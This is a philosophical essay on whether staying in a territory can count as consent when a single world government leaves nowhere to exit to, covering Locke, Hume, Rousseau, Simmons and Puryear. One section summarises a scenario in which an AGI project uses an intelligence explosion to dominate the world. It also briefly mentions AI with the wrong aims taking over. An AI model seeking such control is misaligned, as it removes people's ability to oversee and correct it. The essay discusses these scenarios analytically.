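# Exit, secession and legitimacy when no alternative polity exists

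## Exit, secession and a world with one government

Exit means leaving a government's jurisdiction, and many political arguments depend on people being able to do so. Governments point out that residents are free to leave, and treat those who stay as having agreed to be ruled. Refugees need a border they can cross. Rulers who drive people away lose taxpayers and skilled workers, which gives them a reason to behave better.

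Citizens who object to a law are often told to leave if they don't like it. If one authority governed every habitable place, they could still move to another city, but they would remain under the same authority. It is unclear how well "leave" would then work as an argument for obedience or as practical advice. It is also unclear whether an arrangement within that order, such as a self-governing region with a guaranteed right to move there, could replace the option of leaving.

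The philosopher Rochelle DuFord posed the problem in the title of a 2017 article, *Must a world government violate the right to exit?*, but the worry is much older. In 1776 the historian Edward Gibbon wrote of a Roman who had angered the emperor: "To resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly" (quoted in Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman*). Other peoples lived beyond Rome's frontiers, but a fugitive could not hope to cross the land and sea in between before someone caught him and sent him back. Exit can therefore become impossible gradually, even while foreign countries still exist, because they are no help to people who cannot reach them.

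### The terms

Legitimacy is the moral justification of a government's use of coercive power over those it rules. A government collecting taxes and a gang running a protection racket both take money under threat, but to call the government legitimate is to hold that its threats are morally justified and the gang's are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces a second, descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. The debate about exit concerns the moral sense. If a world government ran every school, everyone might believe in its authority, but that would not settle whether its power was morally justified. On John Rawls's influential view, legitimacy is also a weaker requirement than justice, so showing that a law is unjust does not by itself show that the government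 lacks the right to enforce it.

Political obligation is a duty people owe because of their relation to a government, such as a duty to obey its laws. The oldest philosophical example is Socrates, whom an Athenian jury condemned to death in 399 BC. His friends arranged an escape, but he refused. One of his reasons was that his long residence in Athens amounted to an agreement to obey its laws (*Political Obligation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007).

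Legitimacy can exist without political obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* gives the example of an army that occupies a territory after a just war. The army may be morally justified in coercing the inhabitants, but they have no duty to obey it and may be justified in trying to escape. Similarly, someone could hold that a world government's policing is justified because the alternative is war, but deny that anyone has a duty to obey it.

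Exit can be internal or external. A family that moves from Texas to Vermont for the schools makes an internal exit, since the federal government has authority over both states. Moving from Ireland to England is an external exit, because the family is no longer under the Irish government's authority. The economist Albert Hirschman contrasted exit with voice, which means trying to change an organisation from within by voting, protesting or complaining. Parents who stay in Texas and campaign for a new school board are using voice.

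Secession is a group's withdrawal from a state together with the territory it lives on, as when Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905 and Sweden's government continued to govern Sweden. The people stay where they are and the border moves. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who distinguishes secession from revolution. He says a revolutionary wants to overthrow the government or change it fundamentally, while a secessionist denies its authority only over one group and the land that group occupies.

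A territory or people has autonomy when it governs itself in defined matters but stays under a higher authority. For example, the Scottish Parliament legislates on schools and hospitals, while the British government keeps control of defence and foreign policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, some theorists think a state's persistent violation of an autonomy agreement is one of the wrongs that can give a minority the right to secede. In a world of many states, then, secession can be the fallback when autonomy fails.

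### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a world with one supreme power its usual name, a "singleton". Bostrom (2005) defines it in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, which Bostrom says include taxation and the allocation of territory.

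External exit is impossible under this definition. Bostrom writes that a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe, but only if they were too far apart for causal contact, and nobody can emigrate across such a distance. An independent society is therefore either near enough to disqualify the order as a singleton or too far away to take anyone in. A singleton could let dissidents found a settlement and then leave them alone, but the settlement would exist by permission, so moving to it would be internal exit. Unilateral secession is also impossible by definition, because if a region could break away against the agency's determined opposition, the agency would not be supreme.

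The definition leaves open who or what rules. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, and even a single moral code that has spread everywhere because its followers favour one another and penalise outsiders. Under such a code there is no ruler to petition or flee from, because its followers enforce it themselves.

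A singleton need not look like a world state. It could contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If it were a machine, it might only enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. A person could leave a country with its own flag and parliament, cross a guarded border into the next country, and still live under the same singleton.

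A world federation is a singleton if and only if its centre can defeat any coalition of its members, whatever the federation is called and whatever its charter says about the right to withdraw. Most historical plans for world order fall short of this. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a perpetual and irrevocable alliance, with a permanent congress to settle their disputes. If one prince defied the congress, the others would take up arms against him at common expense. The congress would have relied on its members' forces, so a strong enough group of them could have refused to fight, or fought on the other side. Immanuel Kant wanted an even looser union. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains that his "pacific federation" was to secure the freedom of each member state without acquiring any power like that of a state.

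Kant expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government extends its range. On that view, a singleton would not last, and exit would eventually become possible again. Bostrom suggests instead that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. It would be unwise to rely on Kant's argument, because it rests on the difficulty of governing at a distance and weakens as the means of watching and reaching people improve.

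### Three jobs that exit does

Exit can make staying count as consent, give the oppressed a refuge, and discipline rulers. Political writers often group these functions together as freedom to leave, but they should be distinguished because the absence of any other polity affects each one differently.

On the residence theory, adults consent to a state's authority by continuing to live in its territory. John Locke gave this idea its best-known form, and David Hume ridiculed it with the case of a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by drowning. A person who stays when they could have left has perhaps expressed something by staying, even if nobody ever leaves. If nobody can leave, staying no longer expresses this even for people who are content, because those who are trapped stay too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority attributes to Locke the view that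 a government becomes illegitimate over time if it denies its citizens a right of exit or severely burdens leaving. It is not obvious that this view would make a world government illegitimate, since it might not forbid anyone to leave even though they would have nowhere to go.

Refuge concerns what happens to people rather than how to interpret their conduct. *The Right to Emigrate* (Sharp 2023) grounds the right to leave one's state partly in the protection of basic rights, alongside core freedoms and social equality. A religious minority facing persecution needs a place where the persecutor has no power. How much people lose when there is no other state to flee to depends on who the persecutor is. Someone fleeing a violent family or a bigoted provincial government can find safety through internal exit, and a decent world government might make that easier than it is now, when foreign states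 turn away so many refugees. But internal exit gives no protection against the highest authority itself. The loss is therefore nothing while that authority behaves well and close to total if it turns on some group, which is why Bostrom speaks of having all the eggs in one basket.

Exit disciplines an organisation through the people who remain. Discussing Hirschman, strategy+business' *Exit strategies* remarks that the surest beneficiary of a departure is the person who leaves, and any improvement in the organisation left behind is a side effect. That side effect can still be large. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) collects cases that range widely in scale. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who found a chief too demanding left to join another band, and no lasting central power emerged. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot predicted that asylum in America would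 oblige European governments "to be just and enlightened".

Turgot was too hopeful, because although departures put pressure on a ruler, one who can close the border can do that instead of improving conditions. Hirschman compares two states that were losing people quickly in the 1950s. Ireland's politicians were alarmed, and in 1958 they adopted, without opposition, a national plan to reduce emigration by developing the economy. East Germany built the Berlin Wall.

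A world with one government loses other checks on bad rule besides emigration. Bostrom lists several processes that limit the damage when one state among many goes bad. Rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and more successful societies may serve as models for reform or revolution. None of these processes would operate in a bad singleton. Losing the models could be especially serious, because people who have never seen a better-run society have less to compare their own with. Bostrom allows that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within it, but this safeguard depends on the singleton being good.

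Hirschman expects the owners of capital to turn to voice when they feel that there is "no place else to go", and he thinks this helps to explain why the largest capitalist countries were also the most active in reforming capitalism. This is plausible, since people who cannot leave a problem behind have a stronger motive to fix it. But his examples, Victorian England and the twentieth-century United States, involve rich people in countries with elected legislatures. A government that can safely ignore its people has no reason to listen to them just because they cannot leave.

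### How one government could come about

For most of its history, this question concerned a remote possibility. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* describes a world government as unlikely in the near future, and less likely still after Russia's war in Ukraine and the rise of nationalist movements. That is a reasonable view of whether existing states will agree to merge. But a world government could also arise if a single agency gained a decisive technological lead and used it to stop others from catching up, a route Bostrom mentioned as early as 2005.

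The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar described that route in detail in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (January 2026). They consider the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what human minds can do. They assume that the builders can make the system pursue the aims they give it. Someone then has to choose those aims, and the obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to have the final say, including over later changes. By default, the board would control the AGI and the systems it goes on to build.

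The next step depends on what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If the explosion is large enough, the project soon has systems far beyond human ability, which could give it world domination unless other actors check it quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. It might also seize the resources of space and block others from following, which would close off the one frontier that Bostrom's definition leaves open. At some point the project would be deciding the world's future, including whether to hand power back.

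In their account, how likely this is depends on how fast the explosion runs, how long it lasts, how far the project can manage without outsiders, and who is in charge. A private company is the least likely candidate, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. A government's project has no such authority above it, though other countries might threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking components until they obtained a copy of the system. A consortium of governments would be harder to check this way, because it could include most of the countries able to make such threats.

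MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) nonetheless prefer a consortium, as a guard against autocracy. In the footnotes to the forum version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, they support this preference with a toy calculation that assumes a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If the leaders of *n* democracies would all have to cooperate to seize the project, the chance of autocracy is 0.2 to the power *n*, which is 0.16 per cent for four countries. The multiplication is valid only if the leaders' authoritarian impulses are independent of one another. One commenter on the forum, Ebenezer Dukakis, observed that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots, and that a coalition of democracies might come to behave as one polity with a single point of failure. Authoritarian movements do spread across borders, so the true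 chance could be far higher than the formula gives.

MacAskill and Hadshar call their picture of the project's powers speculative, and their note is work in progress from research that its author does not currently plan to continue. They list other possible outcomes, including that progress stalls and competitors catch up, that AI with the wrong aims takes over, or that countries coordinate well. Their recommendations are "weakly held" and concern only what this one scenario would favour. They grant, for instance, that putting a government in charge might concentrate power further, because governments face fewer checks than companies do. They claim that nobody can currently rule out an explosion fast and concentrated enough to produce a de facto world government. They also want countries outside the project to receive credible reassurances that it will respect their sovereignty, which assumes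 that such a power could make its reassurances credible.

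## Staying as consent: the argument from Locke and its critics

A world government would rule billions of people who had never explicitly agreed to it. Existing governments also lack explicit agreement from most of their citizens, few of whom have sworn allegiance or signed anything. The residence theory is the oldest attempt to show that most citizens have agreed anyway, by staying where they are.

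### From Socrates to Locke

When his friend Crito offered to get him out of prison, Socrates imagined what the Laws of Athens would say to him. *Political Obligation and Authority*, by A. John Simmons, identifies three arguments in their speech: the Laws are like parents to Socrates, they have given him a share of the city's benefits, and he has agreed to obey them by remaining in Athens. Only the third argument depends on exit. In *The Speech of the Laws*, a passage from Plato's *Crito*, the Laws say that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may move to a colony or another city and take his goods with him. Anyone who stays has "entered into an implied contract" to do as the Laws command, unless he can convince them that they are wrong.

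The Laws then cite Socrates' own conduct as evidence. Apart from military service, he had left the city only once, to see the games at the Isthmus. He had raised children there, and at his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty. Later in Plato's *Crito* they add that he had seventy years to consider leaving, without compulsion or deception, and could have gone to Sparta or Crete, whose governments he often praised. Few people fit the argument as well as Socrates, who knew of specific places he could go and had recently turned down a chance to leave.

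John Locke made the argument general. Set out in steps, the case in Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) runs roughly as follows:

1. Adults are naturally free, and only their own consent can put them under a government.
2. Parents cannot give this consent for their children, so each person has to give it on coming of age.
3. People can consent by their conduct as well as in words.
4. Staying in a government's territory, when one is free to leave it, is conduct of this kind.
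5. Nearly all the adults in a settled country stay.

It follows that nearly all of them have consented and owe the government obedience. Locke requires very little for step 4. Owning land counts as tacit consent, and so does taking a lodging for a week, travelling on the highway, or even just being in the territory. He thinks people overlook their own consent because they give it separately, as each comes of age, rather than all together.

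For Locke, tacit consent binds a person for less time than express consent. Someone who has expressly joined a commonwealth remains its subject for life, unless the government dissolves or expels them. A tacit consenter's obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land. Once he has sold or given away his property, he may join another commonwealth, or agree with others to begin a new one *in vacuis locis* (in empty places), on any land they can find "free and unpossessed".

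Locke therefore lets the dissenter move either to a place under another government or to a place under none. If one government ruled every habitable place, neither option would exist, and step 4 would lose the condition that makes it plausible. Locke assumed that such places existed. He says history is full of people who left the government they were born under and set up new ones, and that these little commonwealths multiplied "as long as there was room enough". Some opponents held that people born under a government could never start another. Locke replied that this would mean either that everyone is free or that there is only one lawful government in the world, and he invited them to show which one it was. He meant this as a reduction to absurdity, and it worked well in a world of many kingdoms.

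Locke's theory also has a problem with bad governments. If residence is consent, then people living under the worst tyranny have consented to it, yet Locke denies that anyone can have a duty to obey a tyrant. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin concluded that consent matters very little in Locke's theory, and that the duty to obey really depends on the quality of the government. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, answers that consent can be necessary without being sufficient. If I promise a friend half my income, and also promise to help him commit a murder, only the first promise obliges me, but it does so because I made it, not because giving money away is respectable. I think Simmons has the better reading of Locke. On Pitkin's reading, a world government could earn obedience by governing well, whereas on Simmons's it would also need consent.

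### Hume and Rousseau on the freedom to leave

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume replied that a poor peasant or artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume argued that such a person consents to his ruler no more than a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to its captain.

Hume has other objections that philosophers quote less often. He argues that staying can imply consent only if a man thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people think they owe allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to infer a choice from their staying. Hume also notes that some rulers forbid departure. Under Tiberius, the Romans treated a knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and the old Muscovites punished travel with death. Hume asks whether a prince who banned emigration to keep his kingdom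 from emptying would forfeit the allegiance of all his subjects. He expects the answer no, although the ban has plainly taken away their choice. He also doubts that settlers could recover their natural freedom by moving to Locke's empty places, because their old prince would still claim them.

The philosopher Frank Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, defends Locke by arguing that Hume shows only that hardly any existing state has its citizens' consent, which leaves open whether a state needs it. Hume even calls consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government. Dietrich's defence works against Hume's examples of the artisan and the ship. It works less well against his question about banning emigration, because there Hume argues that if subjects still owe allegiance after losing the choice to leave, their allegiance never came from that choice.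 But this argument only persuades people who agree that subjects would still owe allegiance under a ban, and a follower of Locke can reply that a prince who imposes one has lost his authority.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted the residence theory, but only for free states. He wrote that once a state exists, "residence constitutes consent", and added the restriction in a footnote. In a state that is not free, family, goods, necessity, violence or the lack of a refuge may keep a person in the country against his will, and then his living there implies nothing about his attitude to the contract. The list is a little awkward, because people in free states have families and goods too. But it includes the lack of a refuge, and everyone would lack a refuge under a world government, even one with fair elections and a free press. Rousseau does not say whether he would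 still have called such a state free.

### What counts as consent

Philosophers who base authority on consent generally accept three conditions for consent, which *Consent by Residence* (Puryear 2019) calls liberty, knowledge and intention. The person must act voluntarily. They must know that the act amounts to consent and, at least in general terms, what they are consenting to. They must also intend to consent, or to communicate consent.

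Simmons's main example of genuine tacit consent is a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday rather than Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons thinks this silence counts because several things are true of the meeting:

- The members know that the chairman is asking for their consent.
- They have a reasonable time in which to object, and they know how to do it.
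- They know when that time is over.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have terrible consequences.

If the chairman had asked objectors to show their disagreement by cutting off an arm at the elbow, their silence would tell him nothing.

Residence does badly by this standard. No official asks people at eighteen whether they consent, and there is no set period for objecting. Most people do not know that anyone regards their staying as consent, and they do not intend it that way. The only way to object is to emigrate, which may mean giving up a job, friends and the use of one's own language. Simmons concludes that in most modern states consent can oblige only a very small minority of citizens. The political theorist George Klosko, in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, agrees that later attempts to rescue tacit consent have failed, because people meet the conditions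 only in unusual cases.

Simmons also explains where Locke went wrong. Some acts are signs of consent, while others merely create the same duties that consent would. A person who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to. In the same way, using a state's roads and relying on its police might give people duties of fairness or gratitude, but Locke was mistaken to call this consent. On Simmons's account, approval is not consent either, so the residents of a well-run world state might be delighted with it without having authorised it.

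### Replies on intention and knowledge

Puryear tries to show that consent does not require intention. On a visit to Barbados, he came to a port terminal with a sign saying that anyone who entered was consenting to a search. He read the sign and went in because he wanted to reach the streets of Bridgetown. He did not intend to consent or to communicate consent. Still, if the guards had searched him, he could not have complained that he never agreed to it.

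This seems right to me, and other philosophers have used similar cases. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes a park with a notice that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. Visitors go in to enjoy themselves, without thinking that they are taking on an obligation. For Raz, a visitor's state of mind still matters, because a person consents by acting, or failing to act, in the belief that this will change what someone else may or must do. Most people who stay in the country where they grew up have no such belief, so the residence theory fails Raz's test as well as Simmons's.

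Staying is also less deliberate than walking through a door. Puryear therefore adds an example about a party, adapted from one by the philosopher Michael Huemer. The host announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock consents to a charge on their credit card for the cleaning. A guest hears this, gets absorbed in conversation and is still there at half past ten. She had meant to leave, but Puryear thinks the host may charge her. He argues that people can consent by inaction without intending the inaction.

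Both examples rely on a notice. Puryear partly acknowledges this when he says that without the sign, he would have had a valid complaint about the search. The examples also rely on ownership, since the host can attach conditions to staying because the house is the host's. A defender of the residence theory has to establish, among other things, that a state has a comparable right over its whole territory, including a right to tell people born there to accept its terms or leave. The guest also has a home to go to, where the host's terms do not apply.

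The best-known defence on the question of knowledge is the philosopher Harry Beran's 1977 argument, which Puryear sets out. Beran claims that educated adults in modern states know that a person who remains in a state on coming of age accepts full membership in it, that accepting membership in an association with rules, without coercion or deception, creates an obligation to obey the rules, and that the state is such an association. These claims together entail that remaining creates an obligation to obey the law. Many people never draw this conclusion, but Beran thinks their ignorance may be negligent, since they ought to consider what their new status and rights involve.

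Simmons replied that Beran merely asserts that ordinary people know these things. People do not behave as though they joined an association on their eighteenth birthday, and Simmons finds it "ridiculous" to call them negligent for not thinking they did. Puryear is confident that people know the state has rules and that members of associations must follow the rules, but he concedes that they may well not know that remaining means accepting membership.

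The word "accepts" also raises a difficulty. A person can accept membership only if they could have declined it. In Beran's argument, a person declines by leaving, so his claim about remaining assumes that there is somewhere else to live.

Puryear argues that people should know that staying is consent, even if they do not. Educated adults understand that they submit to a foreign government's authority when they enter its country. He says they can then easily see that they consent to their own government's authority by remaining at home, and that anyone who fails to see this is inexcusably ignorant. He supports this with a case that Simmons himself accepts, in which a man orders food in a restaurant without realising that he has to pay. The man owes the money if he should have known better.

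A tourist who knows that the local police will arrest her for breaking the law knows only that she is subject to it. A kidnapping victim taken to the same country would know that too, and nobody would say that she had consented. The restaurant comparison does not help much either. A man who orders a meal should know that he has to pay, because that is an established custom that nearly everyone else knows. There is no comparable custom that living in one's country of birth counts as consent. Philosophers who have studied the question for years disagree about whether it does, so it is hard to blame a nineteen-year-old for not knowing the answer.

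Governments could remedy most of this. Dietrich points out that a state could formally ask its citizens whether they endorse their membership, or tell them that it will treat continued residence as approval. A world government could write to everyone on their eighteenth birthday. After that, nobody could plead ignorance, and Puryear's terminal example suggests it would matter less that they hadn't meant to consent. But the sign in Barbados was fair partly because Puryear could have turned round at the door, and the letter would be fair only if its recipients could also refuse.

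### The immigrant and the native

The residence theory works much better for some residents than for others. Hume thought the truest tacit consent of this kind comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws. An engineer who compares Canada with Australia and moves to Canada has acted voluntarily and knows whose laws she will have to follow. She may not have meant to take on obligations, but moving was a definite act at a definite time, and she could have chosen not to do it. Her case is less clear if she was fleeing a war and Canada was the only country that would take her.

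Someone born in Canada has made no such choice. Locke would answer that the native makes it on coming of age. He argues that a child is born a subject of no government, and gives the example of an Englishman's son born in France, who may choose his country when he grows up. But that young man has two governments to choose between, and so has some reason to ask which he belongs to. Most natives have no such reason, and many would say, as Hume observed, that they were simply born Canadian.

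Hume observed that an immigrant's allegiance is more voluntary than a native's, yet princes expect it and rely on it less. If allegiance came from consent, one would expect the opposite. This is evidence about what rulers and subjects believe rather than what they owe, but it counts against the suggestion that everyone already understands residence as a contract.

Immigrants are the clearest cases of consent by residence, and a world government would have none, because nobody would live outside it. Moving to another province might count as consent to that province's laws, but not to the world government's authority. The founding generation might have given express consent, for instance in a referendum, but on Locke's own principle they could not consent for their children, and within a lifetime everyone alive would have been born under that government.

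Locke also says that living quietly under a country's laws does not make a person a member of it. A foreigner may live there for life, with a duty to obey, without becoming its subject, because only an express promise can make him one. Under a single world government, a person who never made that promise would be a lifelong foreigner with no country of their own.

### Costly exits and missing ones

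Hume treats the artisan and the man on the ship as the same kind of case, but the artisan has somewhere to go and cannot afford to get there, while the man on the ship could leave only by jumping into the ocean.

The artisan's difficulty in leaving is a matter of degree and varies from person to person. A merchant who speaks French and has money abroad may be quite free to leave a country that his neighbour cannot. The difficulty also depends on policy. Athens let its emigrants take their goods, and a modern state could go further by paying fares, teaching languages and continuing to pay pensions abroad. There is no exact point at which leaving becomes easy enough for staying to count as consent, but we can tell which changes would bring staying closer to consent.

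*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Michael Davis, 2017) reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which evidence can rebut. The harder it is to leave a country, the less support staying gives to that presumption. Suppose that 90 per cent of a country's people accept its government, 10 per cent reject it, and everyone who accepts it stays. If half of the objectors leave, about 95 per cent of the remaining residents accept the government. If leaving is so expensive that only a tenth of the objectors go, the figure is about 91 per cent. If nobody can leave, it remains 90 per cent, and staying is no evidence of whether a person accepts the government.

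On this reading, having nowhere to go is the lowest point on the same scale. But no policy could raise a world government above that point while it remained the only government. Even if it gave every artisan a fortune and a passport, they would have no other government to live under. Differences in wealth or adventurousness would not matter either, since everyone would face the same obstacle.

The alternatives need not be attractive. Dietrich imagines a socialist who would like to found a socialist republic but finds no one to join him. He could emigrate, move to a breakaway vegan republic, or live among anarchists in a territory set aside for them, an idea Dietrich takes from Beran. He dislikes all of these options and stays where he is. Dietrich thinks he has tacitly consented, because the option he really wants would require forcing other people to take part. That conclusion is demanding,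 but each option the socialist rejected would have freed him from the state's authority, and a resident of a singleton would have no such option.

It could be objected that people today already have no real exit, since, as Simmons has argued, everyone must live in some state and all states make much the same core demands. A person who rejects government as such already has nowhere to go, and would lose very little under a single world government. But most dissenters object to something narrower, such as a state religion or a particular ruling party, and for them another state can be a real alternative even if it also collects taxes. A world government would remove that alternative, and with it the choice that was supposed to make their staying count as consent. The residence theory would then hold only if people can stay voluntarily in a place they are unable to leave. Puryear argues that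 they can, using Locke's example of a man content to be in a locked room.

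## Whether staying can count as consent when nobody can leave

Locke used the locked room in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), a book about the mind rather than government. Somebody carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes to find a person he has been longing to see there, and he happily stays. In the passage, which Peped's *Extract 2* reproduces, Locke says nobody will doubt that the man's stay is voluntary.

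Puryear uses the example against the most common objection to the residence theory, which is that people who can't leave a country don't stay in it voluntarily. Locke's man can't leave the locked room either, but the lock isn't why he stays, since he would stay even if the door were open.

Harry Frankfurt made a similar argument about moral responsibility in 1969, against the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* retells his counterexample, in which Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene. Black will step in only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems as responsible for it as he would have been without Black.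 Puryear gives a locked-room example with the same structure, in which the door is open but someone stands ready to lock it if the man tries to leave.

Puryear concludes that people act voluntarily if and only if they do what they want. He guesses that fewer than one in ten residents of the United States live there unwillingly. He thinks most of the rest would turn down an easy move abroad, or even to a libertarian paradise, because of loyalty, attachment to people and places, or inertia. He was writing about liberal democracies in a world of many states, but his reasoning doesn't require a second state. If a contented woman in Ohio consents by staying even though no other country would give her a visa, a contented subject of a world government seems to consent by staying too.

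People sometimes want a thing only because everything else is worse. Puryear addresses this with an example from Michael Otsuka's book *Libertarianism without Inequality*, in which a person climbs a tree to escape a flood. She chooses the tree under duress, so her choice can't count as consent. Otsuka's test is whether a person finds her situation "positively attractive in absolute terms", and Puryear thinks most citizens of liberal democracies do.

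The philosopher Serena Olsaretti has a slightly different test. As Bornschein (2022) explains it in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, a choice is non-voluntary if and only if someone makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. A worker whose only alternative is starvation still works voluntarily if she would have taken the job anyway. Otsuka's test and Olsaretti's can give different results for a resident who likes her country in absolute terms but would move tomorrow if a slightly better one admitted her. She passes Otsuka's test but arguably fails Olsaretti's, since she stays for lack of anywhere else to live.

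### What the locked room leaves out

Locke calls the man's stay in the locked room voluntary, but immediately adds that he "is not at liberty not to stay". His point was that an act can be voluntary without being free. Puryear notes this distinction but treats the two ideas as equivalent for the purposes of consent. A critic who thinks consent requires liberty as well as willingness can accept everything Locke says about the room and still deny that the man has consented to anything.

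Suppose the jailer comes in the next morning with a bill for the night's lodging. The man stayed voluntarily and enjoyed himself, but it is hard to see why he should pay. It would make no difference if the jailer had shouted the price through the door the night before, because the man had no way to decline. Puryear's party guest, who stayed past ten o'clock and owed a cleaning charge, could have left. Puryear says the host may charge her partly because nobody "stopped you from leaving". Simmons doubts more generally that staying voluntarily is enough to signal consent, since a person must also have a reasonably easy way to dissent.

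Frankfurt's argument works better for spoken consent than for consent by staying. Suppose a surgeon intends to operate whatever her patient says. The patient, unaware of this, thinks it over and says yes. He has consented, even though a refusal would have changed nothing. A second patient, bound and gagged, happens to want the operation. He has not consented, because he would have lain there just the same if he had been against it. In a closed world, someone who says yes to the government when asked is like the first patient, while someone who merely goes on living there is more like the second.

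Locke's man also doesn't know that the door is locked. A puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* suggests why this could matter. I cannot decide to jump over my house, because I know it is impossible, and for the same reason I cannot really decide to refrain from jumping over it. Locke's man can decide to stay because he thinks he could leave. The subjects of a singleton would know that they had nowhere else to go, so although they might be very glad to be there, they would not have decided to stay.

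Otsuka's test also gets easier to pass as the government's territory grows. A woman who is glad to live in Portugal has some reason to prefer it to Spain, but under a world government she might be glad to live in its territory only because that is where there is air to breathe and where her family is. Puryear says explicitly that he is talking about people's willingness to remain, not their willingness to accept the government's authority. With many states the two are at least connected, because someone who stays in Portugal could have had another government by leaving. Under a singleton, she could not get another government even if she were willing to give up her home and family, so we can't infer her attitude to the government from her attachment to them.

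### Who removed the options

Simmons accepts part of Puryear's case. In a 2010 passage that Puryear quotes, he grants that a person may freely choose to spend the evening at home even if someone has secretly blocked the exits. But he holds that consent given only because there are no other options typically does not bind, "especially where others have removed those options precisely in order to compel consent". He adds that a state exploits people's vulnerability when it makes those who find themselves in its territory choose between consenting and emigrating. Puryear replies that this kind of exploitation requires getting people to do something against their will, and that nobody has done this to a man who is glad to be in a locked room.

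If a world government conquered the last independent countries to deny its opponents a refuge, Simmons's principle would clearly apply to the residents who would leave if they could. They would be staying only because this government took away their alternatives, so it couldn't cite their staying as agreement.

The contented residents' staying may count as consent despite the government's conduct. Simmons argues in his earlier book that a promise to a villain can bind. Extortion would void the promise by making it involuntary, but the villain's bad character alone would not. If the conquest played no part in why these residents stay, the government did not extort their decision to stay. The conquest is, however, some evidence of how many residents are contented. A government that expected nearly everyone to stay would have had little reason to abolish the alternatives, unless it had another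 aim, such as preventing its rivals from arming.

Another world government might have inherited its position. Perhaps the last independent states joined it by treaty two centuries ago, and no living official took part. Philosophers have debated a comparable case from Gordon Barnes. A traveller lost in the desert meets a man who knows the way out and offers to let her follow him. She has no alternative, but he does her no injustice. Olsaretti agrees, but thinks it would be unjust if he helped her only on condition that she sign a contract to work for him for ten years at subsistence wages. He would then be deliberately contributing to her forced choice. Bornschein questions this, because the guide is not responsible for her being lost.

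A government that inherited a closed world and only keeps the peace resembles Barnes's guide. If it announces that everyone who stays has agreed to all its laws, it starts to resemble the guide with the contract, because it uses a lack of alternatives that it did not create to obtain something more. Bornschein may be right that the guide did not cause the traveller's predicament, but the traveller still signs only because she would otherwise die in the desert. Olsaretti's definition depends on why a person chooses, and residents who want to leave stay for the same reason whether their rulers closed the exits or inherited a world without any. Neither government therefore has their consent, though the conqueror has also wronged them by closing the exits.

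A government that inherits a world with no other polity may still become responsible for the lack of an exit. If it could let a community become independent and refuses, it is now choosing to leave people with nowhere else to go.

### One hundred residents

Suppose a territory has 100 adult residents, all of whom know that the government treats staying as consent. If they could move elsewhere, 85 would stay and 15 would leave.

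If people can leave, the 15 who refuse do so, and the government has the consent of everyone who remains. The classical consent theorists needed this result because, as Simmons explains, they held that a government is legitimate only if it has authority over all its citizens, and that nobody can have an obligation to an illegitimate government. A single refusal would therefore release everyone from obligation, unless the person who refused left.

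If nobody can leave, all 100 people stay. On Puryear's view, the 85 have consented, but he grants that people like the 15 have not, at least not by residing there. By the classical standard, the government is then illegitimate and even the 85 owe it nothing.

Consent theorists have tried to avoid this result by appealing to the majority. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau all let a majority choose the form of government. But Simmons reads them, less confidently in Rousseau's case, as saying that this choice binds only the founders, who had first agreed unanimously to accept whatever the majority chose. On this reading, the majority's choice doesn't bind the 15, because they never made that agreement.

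A more promising view is that a government can be legitimate in relation to some citizens and not others. Simmons calls this an obvious way out, though he knows of no classical writer who took it. Harry Beran's modern consent theory is similar. Puryear quotes him as saying that the theory need not give a government authority over every adult within its borders, so long as it is possible to create states in which the vast majority have consented.

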